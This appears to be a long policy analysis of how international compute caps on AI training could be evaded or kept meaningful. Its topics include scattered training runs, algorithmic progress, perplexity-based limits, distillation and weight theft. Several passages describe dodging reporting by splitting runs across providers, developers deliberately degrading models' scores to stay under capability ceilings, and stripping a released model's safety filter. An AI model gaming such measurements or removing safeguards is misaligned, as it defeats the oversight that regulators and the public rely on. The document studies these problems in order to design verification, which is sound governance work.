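For an agreement, though, the distance to the frontier is the wrong thing to measure. What matters is the distance to the cap. The EU's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is only about 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B, or roughly one year's growth at the recent rate, and some draft treaties would set lower limits. The links would probably not prevent it either. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's network to handle a run with 64 times the compute, and that overlapping communication with computation could add another factor of four. Together that gives

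6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nobody has tried all of these techniques together at that scale, and the network would have needed many more chips. But open networks could reach a cap near 10²⁵ FLOP in a few years, and better algorithms would make the models they trained more capable. Open networks would take much longer to reach a cap a hundred times higher.

### Company campuses and scattered servers

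Kryś and colleagues distinguish what they call distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computers and nobody is in overall charge. People often confuse the two.

Large companies have taken up distributed training because of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place, even in the United States, and easier to find across several counties or states. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but says companies will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

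Training one model across many sites was becoming more common in late 2026. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that power and cooling were forcing the largest clusters out of single buildings. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 km apart by private fibre and presents them to the customer as one cluster.

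Inspectors could easily find sites like these. A leading training run draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, so even a site drawing a tenth of that would be conspicuous. It would be harder to tell which sites are being used to train the same model.

Scattered servers are harder to find, but the public networks have been more centralised than their descriptions suggest. Pluralis ran a single gatekeeper program that admitted each computer to the run. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through one company's storage service. A government that wanted to stop either run could have contacted Pluralis or the storage company. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for it. If those developers succeed, regulators will have no single point of control to act on, which *Hardware-Level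 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the "no off-switch problem".

A mixture of the two, in which one organisation directs the run but every site is small, would probably be a greater threat to an agreement between states. Kryś and colleagues discuss a version in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers, none of which sees a job large enough to report. They call this "compute structuring", a name that recalls the banking offence of splitting up a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit. They were unsure how likely anyone was to try it.

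### Counting chips per site or compute per run

Whether an unreported training run spread across many sites breaks a rule depends on what the rule measures. One agreement might require states to report every site with more than 1,000 AI chips, and another might require them to report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP wherever the chips are, so states would have to report it under the second agreement. Under the first, they would have to report only the sites with more than 1,000 chips.

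| Use of 10,000 chips | Site rule (over 1,000 chips) | Run rule (over 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One run at one site | reported | reported |
| The same run over 20 sites of 500 chips | not reported | reported |
| 100 separate small runs at one site | reported | not reported |

The site rule misses the scattered run but catches the data centre full of small, possibly harmless jobs. The run rule handles both cases correctly. It also removes the incentive to scatter, because a developer who spreads a run over 20 sites uses the same allowance as it would at one site and gets a weaker model. With a penalty of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, the scattered run would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site.

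A rule about sites is much easier to check than a rule about training runs. An inspector can walk into a building and count chips, but the records of a run may be spread across 20 buildings with several owners. The parties to the JCPOA had a milder version of this problem with Iran's heavy water, which was either barely or far over the limit depending on whether the stock in Oman counted. They agreed on how much water there was and where it was, whereas an inspector checking a scattered training run might not know which sites to include.

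An agreement could use both rules. Inspectors would use site reports to decide where to look, and the limit on training runs would define a violation. Inspectors would still have no reports on the small sites.

### Lower thresholds and chip registration

The simplest fix is to lower the site threshold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 chips of the same kind. Three unreported sites could hold them if the threshold were 1,000 chips. Hiding them would take about 30 sites with a threshold of 100, and more than 360 with a threshold of eight, the number in one server. Each added site means more owners, staff and suppliers who might reveal the run, and more time lost sending data between sites.

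The rule also covers many more people whose work is of no interest to inspectors. Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI hardware equal to 15.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If all of it were in servers of eight, a threshold of eight would cover nearly two million servers, many of them in universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. The number of extra sites would be much smaller because most chips are in large data centres, but inspectors could still visit only a sample.

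Registration tracks the chips themselves, so it does not depend on the size of each site. Each chip would get an entry in a register when it left the factory, and owners would report sales and moves. Similarly, the JCPOA had the IAEA keep an inventory of centrifuge rotor tubes so that Iran could not secretly equip a second plant from its declared stock. A chip register would show that the 20 sites in the example belonged to one company and held 10,000 chips in total.

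It would also give other governments a number they could check. In an agreement between states, the government that reports the sites may be the one breaking the rules. There are so few chip manufacturers that a foreign government could compare their sales records with what the state declared.

AI chips, however, have many owners and uses, unlike the rotor tubes, which Iran alone owned and made for one purpose. Millions of chips were also in service before any register existed. A register that began with new chips would take years to cover most of those in use, while a register of old chips would depend on owners reporting them. Either register would also reveal which companies were expanding and where, so the companies would want it kept confidential.

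Consumer graphics cards are a further problem, since Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on them. Registering every gaming computer would be intrusive and probably unworkable. The argument for exempting these cards is that it would be hard to reach a high cap with them. Simple scaling from Pluralis-8B suggests that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 130,000 contributors for 40 days. Folding@home once gathered 280,000 graphics cards, so this is possible, but an appeal for that many volunteers would be very hard to keep secret. The exemption would be much riskier under a cap of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

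### Adding the sites together

A register records who owns the chips but not what they are used for. If 20 unrelated owners each lent 500 chips to the same training run, no entry would look suspicious. An agreement would therefore also need an aggregation rule that treats sites as one when they work on the same model.

A rule for training across many sites is awkward to draft. One based on common ownership would miss the 20 lenders. It would also be hard to apply to the service Lagonsin describes, in which one company's data centres house a cluster that a second company sells to its customers. A rule based on physical connection would cover almost everything, since nearly every data centre is on the internet. The remaining option is a rule based on the training run itself, under which the developer declares all the sites it uses and the site operators confirm the declaration.

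Confirmation depends on operators knowing their customers and sharing information with each other. Kryś and colleagues say that detecting a divided run would be hard unless cloud providers shared information, and in 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly. But the providers are competitors, and their customers expect privacy. Sharing across borders would also require one government to let another see who was renting its companies' chips. States might accept that for a few very large runs, but they are less likely to accept it for every customer with a few servers.

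Another proposed countermeasure to distributed training, listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is to restrict the network equipment that links chips together. But INTELLECT-1 went 38 minutes between exchanges, so its links would have had to fall to about 70 Mb/s before its servers spent even half their time waiting. That is close to a home upload speed, and no government could hold ordinary businesses to it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls instead target the connections inside each server and the speed of the chips' memory, which every site still needs however rarely it exchanges data with the others.

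Mueller, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes the most sweeping objection. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. He is close to right about models the size of Pluralis-8B, which any few hundred people with good graphics cards could train. He is less persuasive about large training runs. Low-communication methods let a developer spread chips across more sites, but they do not reduce the number of chips needed, and usually increase it. Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but only if they supplied eight of the most advanced chips on the market.

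## Algorithmic progress under a compute cap

Better training methods reduce the compute a training run needs, which spreading the run across scattered sites does not. A developer can therefore stay under a fixed compute cap and still train a more capable model every year. The best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. After three years at that rate, a run at the cap could match one that would have needed about 23 times as much compute at the start.

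The JCPOA's negotiators faced a similar problem with uranium, because Iran was developing better centrifuges. They limited the type of centrifuge as well as the number, so a new design could not raise the plant's output. Inspectors can identify a centrifuge's type by sight, but not the training method a chip is running.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some starting date. If today's methods need half as much compute as those of the starting year, 10²⁵ FLOP now does the work of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then. With a halving time of eight months, the gain after three years is

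2^(36 ÷ 8) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23.

By then, a cap fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the parties signed. To keep the permitted capability constant, they would have to cut the cap to about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train Covenant-72B over the internet.

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The results measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. They started from a standard formula for the loss L,

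L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the rest are constants. They then assumed that each passing year multiplies N and D by fixed factors. If a 2022 model does better than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the formula credits the difference to method, and treats the newer model as if it were bigger and had read more.

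The best fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a very wide range once it compounds:

| Halving time | Gain in three years | What a 10²⁵ FLOP cap would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 256-fold | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 14.3 months | 5.7-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The low end would mean a 17-million-fold gain in three years, so the data can't determine the rate precisely. One reason is that newer models were usually also bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of method and scale. Another is that the formula cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014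 to 2023, but nothing in the data set directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

The study attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to greater compute, and only 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. This gives some support to the case for a cap, which would stop the larger source of improvement.

### Gains that grow with scale

A halving time expresses algorithmic progress as a function of time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of this progress came from using more compute. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Most of the modern components individually saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer from an older type of network called the LSTM,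 made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, however. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, gives a 352-fold gap. Better advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, and 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms, depends on scale.

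The 352-fold and 3,360-fold figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million parameters. But if the pattern is right, part of the measured progress would stop under a cap. The transformer's advantage grew each year partly because developers kept training bigger models, so it would stop growing if compute did. At a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain. At that pace, the three-year gain would be about 2.5-fold instead of 23-fold.

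A realistic cap would still leave plenty of room for new methods that only work at scale, though. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 800 times the 2023 budget in the study. It would remove the extra gain that comes from increasing compute, but not the gain from methods discovered later.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought accepts that scale inflates the estimates but thinks the effect is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he guesses that AI companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, not with those of 2012. He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain looks like

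10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.

If the company had tried its new methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. Over three years, the first figure compounds to a 37-fold gain and the second to about 16-fold. Even with this correction, a fixed cap would have lost most of its force. Davidson also mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside the companies. If true, three years would bring a thousandfold gain, less whatever part came from scale.

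### The jump in 2026

Both studies of past progress stop at 2023. The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published the company's internal loss measurements in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, as a shared basis for safety standards.

The measurements cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that the first, GPT-3.5, scored about 0.99. If the score uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37 percent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that average would be about 50 percent.

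In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. More compute alone would not normally cause this acceleration, because each doubling of N or D in the formula above reduces loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce a slowing decline.

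A burst of discovery is one possible explanation, but there are more mundane ones. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the main stage of training on text. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips it already had. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

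The graph plots loss against release date rather than training compute, so it can't show how much of the fall in loss a compute cap would have prevented. On gw's account, a cap could have prevented a good deal of it.

Loss also misses much of what changed before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining scores, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of the reasoning models that this training produced. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models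 was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it requires more computation each time someone uses the model, which a cap on training would not count.

### Large experiments, or small ones and thought?

A cap would slow the search for better methods only if that search needs a lot of compute. If researchers can find improvements with small experiments and careful thought, a capped developer would keep finding them.

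One past mistake suggests that small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on bigger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 another team showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues write that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the first experiments. At that size the two rules perform about equally well, and their results differ only in larger runs. Some useful methods may even look harmful in a small test, and a developer that could never run a large one might discard them.

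Yet Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage by training models at several sizes, all small enough to fit on a phone, and comparing the slopes. Knowing where to look helped them greatly, but a researcher under a cap could use the same technique on new ideas.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found large gains at small scale. They combined public training recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months. The tests were fairly easy question-and-answer benchmarks, and other people had already discovered the methods, perhaps with far larger experiments. Still, the gains did appear in runs this small, and a 10¹⁹ FLOP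 run takes one modern AI chip about seven hours.

Research also needs less human thought now, because AI systems do some of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. In the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and thought that AI help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

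In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the thread's pseudonymous owner doubts that explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to do much research. Anthropic's later speed-up could be the same one-time change, a year later. This comparison is a good reason not to treat the public scores as proof of AI-driven research. However, METR had also seen internal company data.

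The usual proposal, a cap near 10²⁵ FLOP on each training run, would hardly restrict this research, and negotiators should expect it to continue. The 10,000 chips that could do one run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days could instead do 3.5 million runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, or run a great many AI systems as researchers. The evidence that the biggest gains depend on scale matters mainly if the cap is far below the frontier or applies to a developer's total compute.

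### A cap that falls on a schedule

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve. If the cap started at 10²⁵ FLOP and halved every eight months, it would be 3.5 × 10²⁴ after one year, 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.4 × 10²³ after three.

Inspectors would count chips and hours as they would for a fixed cap, but the runs they had to catch would keep shrinking. After three years, a forbidden 100-day run could need as few as 130 chips instead of 2,900, and a developer could put the 17 servers holding them in an ordinary office building. The chips from the first year would still exist, so a state would own 23 times the hardware it needed for the largest permitted run. It could train a forbidden model in 100 days unless it had given up the surplus chips or let inspectors monitor them.

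The parties would also have to agree on the rate in advance. After three years, a schedule based on a halving time of eight months would be four times too strict if the true figure were 14.3 months, and 11 times too loose if it were 4.5 months. The parties could correct the schedule each year by measuring how much compute the best methods needed to reach a fixed test result. But each improvement a developer disclosed would lower its own cap, so developers would have a strong reason to keep their best methods out of the measurement.

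### Thresholds on measured capability

A limit on what a model can do automatically accounts for better methods, because it applies however the developer reached that capability. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

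Companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, an objection Davidmanheim (2026) raised in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day the proposal appeared. Developers split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.77 per token, while the other divides it into 1,700 and scores 0.59. If the minimum allowed score were 0.69, only the second would be in breach. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

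Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Companies usually want their models to score well on benchmarks, but a ceiling would give them a reason to make their models score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be unclear, such as a company that switched from training its models to predict the next token to training them on a different task.

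In an agreement between states, this would mean giving foreign inspectors access to a country's most valuable models and the code that produced them. Counting chips would reveal much less, and inspectors can do it before training starts. Nobody can measure a model until it exists, although developers can forecast its loss fairly well.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica summarises Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman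 AI researchers.

They also warn of an overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. If a company kept improving its methods at the eight-month rate through a three-year pause, it could apply a 23-fold gain as soon as the limit ended or it decided to cheat. Someone could also steal the methods during the pause. The JCPOA left a similar overhang in centrifuge designs.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay is worth something even if faster progress follows. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

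### Limits on experimental compute

Limiting the compute that developers use for research could restrict that build-up. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 AI companies use at most 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

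In their example of a company today, research on capabilities takes 64 percent of compute, so the 15 percent cap would cut it to less than a quarter of its present level. But the amount of compute the cap allows would grow with the company's total. Once that total had increased 4.3-fold, the company could use as much compute for capabilities research as it does now. An agreement meant to last more than a year or two would therefore need a limit in FLOP as well.

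Checking the limit requires knowing how chips are used as well as where they are. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to tell those uses apart, although much safety work also involves training models. Compute they cannot monitor is an even bigger problem, because a developer could use it for the forbidden research. Lifland argues that this problem affects almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research, including rules that do not mention compute.

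A company with enough undeclared chips could run many small experiments, which may be all it needs to make important discoveries. The disagreement about scale therefore affects what auditors have to find. They have to find large clusters if important discoveries require runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but single servers if runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP are enough.

### Secrecy, and limits on research itself

Developers could also keep new methods secret. Other states and companies would then have to discover each method themselves, so it would not immediately let everyone do more with their allowed compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason for slowing American research, which is that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal.

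Secrecy does not restrain the developer that made the discovery. It is also nearly impossible to verify, because an inspector can check that a company has stopped publishing and guards its code, but not that an engineer who changed jobs has said nothing. Secrecy also conflicts with the other measures, since the parties cannot set a falling cap sensibly or audit a capability test without knowing what methods developers have. OpenAI hesitated to publish even a curve of 13 numbers because it would help competitors judge the company's position.

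The most direct measure is to restrict the research. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting progress in pretraining algorithms alongside the limit on perplexity, and some draft treaties would ban certain kinds of research. The JCPOA banned computer models of a bomb, but for centrifuges it restricted only building prototypes, which inspectors could check.

A large test run is the closest equivalent in AI research to a prototype. A rule might require approval for any experimental run above 10²² FLOP, an amount of compute that would take an eight-chip server about 36 days. Inspectors could plausibly enforce that limit in registered data centres, but they could not enforce a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also cannot check what ideas researchers, or AI systems working for them, come up with between runs.

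Once a method is public, none of these measures can withdraw it. The calandria at Arak was a single vessel, which Iran could disable and inspectors could check. A training method may be a few pages of mathematics and a few hundred lines of code. Deleting one copy leaves the others, and people who have read the method can write it out again. Prime Intellect was using the DiLoCo training method about a year after Google DeepMind published it.

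The chemistry for separating plutonium has been public since the 1950s, but the JCPOA could still close that route by banning reprocessing plants. An AI agreement can likewise control the chips needed to run a published method. However, the compute needed to reach a given AI capability has been halving about every eight months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at a similar rate.

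### Do compute thresholds stay meaningful?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that a fixed number of operations soon stops corresponding to any particular level of danger. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the eight-month halving rate, by December 2026 a developer could match a model from just above that line with about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and avoid the extra duties. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 also came from a stage of training that early thresholds were barely designed to cover.

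Over time, a fixed threshold also catches more models that are no longer remarkable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so many developers will routinely cross a threshold that only the leaders crossed a few years earlier.

The defence of a compute cap rests partly on the same findings. Better methods help the developers with the most compute at least as much as anyone else, and more if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale. The largest runs should therefore keep producing most of the most capable models, and a threshold that moves with the frontier will continue to cover them. Compute also remains the only quantity an outsider can check before a model exists and without seeing its code. Lifland's argument that other restrictions depend on knowing how developers use their compute also supports focusing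 on compute.

This is a good defence of thresholds that decide which models deserve a closer look, as the EU's does, but a weaker defence of a cap, which has to ensure that no model below it is too dangerous. If a reporting threshold is a year out of date, regulators will overlook some models they should have examined, whereas an equally outdated cap lets developers legally train models with almost three times the effective compute the parties meant to allow.

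## Copying, distilling and extending existing models

A developer that starts from an existing model may need so little new training that a compute cap hardly affects it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek doubled its model's score on a mathematics competition with further training that cost about 5 percent as much as the original training.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a stronger teacher model gives to every possible next token. This normally requires access to the teacher's weights, the file that holds its parameters. In the other form, the student learns to predict the teacher's written answers like any other text, so any developer who can buy those answers can use it.

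Distillation takes little compute because the student model is corrected at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model usually gets feedback only on whether its whole answer was right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a comparison from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and reached 74.4 percent on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6 percent. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which Alibaba could do because it owned both models. An outsider buying only the teacher's text might get worse results.

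### How much capability passes to the student

DeepSeek used only text when it distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller open models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the size of the data set as 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. The students went through it two or three times. For the student with 32 billion parameters, three passes come to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

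One server with eight modern AI chips could do that in about nine days. It is one four-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The scores are percentages:

| Test | R1 (teacher) | Distilled student | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
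| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) states in a note that this distillation used the teacher's probabilities. That appears to be a mistake, since DeepSeek and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) both describe ordinary training on generated text. The difference matters for an agreement because a company without access to R1's weights could have done the same with purchased answers.

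Smaller students lose more of their teacher's ability, and they lose more on some tasks than on others. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME math exam, three times the score of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. On the science test it scored 33.8 percent, below GPT-4o's 49.9. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute "several times" without closing it. A three- to fivefold saving would still equal 13 to 19 months of algorithmic progress, at a rate that halves the compute needed every eight months.

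Newer experiments also show large gains on narrow tasks. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the written reasoning of three commercial models. Its score on simple arithmetic word problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, while training on questions and answers alone raised it to 3.4 percent. On harder problems the reasoning added little. The model scored 12 to 16 percent with it and 11 percent with only questions and answers.

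A student model rarely surpasses its teacher overall, though it can on a single task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles. Distillation therefore mostly helps weaker models catch up with stronger ones. If every state kept to the cap from the start, distillation could not produce a model much more capable than the best permitted one. The danger is greatest when the strongest teachers were trained before the cap took effect or belong to a state that never joined the agreement.

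### Large-scale distillation in 2025 and 2026

Around the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June 2026 Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges, made over about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

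Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least 35 times the R1 data set. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He also warned that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

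A joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), goes much further, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and its predecessor V3, but those two models came out months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates of the DeepSeek models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a model builder, argues instead that the effect of distillation is oversold and that Chinese companies would not slow down much without it.

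Public capability scores can't show how much of a Chinese model's performance comes from distillation. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on outputs of Claude Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap is small, but SCSP cautions that such scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of good Chinese engineering. A White House memo of April 2026 argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) disputed this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

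Lambert's middle position fits the measurements best. Training on distilled text gives a student model a fast start, but to match a leading model, its developer must still run large-scale reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

### Stolen and released weights

Copying a model's weights requires no training and produces an identical model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. DeepSeek's instructions for running it call for 16 chips.

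Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the next inventory will be 8 kg short. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out.

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights itself. DeepSeek put R1 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The company could delete the page, but people who had downloaded the model would still have their copies and could post them again. Nobody keeps a list of who has a copy. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off or force an update.

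Released models lose some of their protection too. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 without the company's external filter gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of questions when testers added prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The filter reduced that to 4 percent, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out. DeepSeek acknowledges that further training can also compromise the protections inside the model.

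Once a model is released, other developers can distill it by training their own models on its outputs. The American company Thinking Machines used outputs of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful, whereas using GPT or Claude outputs in the same way would have broken their owners' terms. Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek found that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

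### Adding compute after pretraining

DeepSeek's V3, the starting point for R1, used 37 billion of its parameters on each token and read 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about

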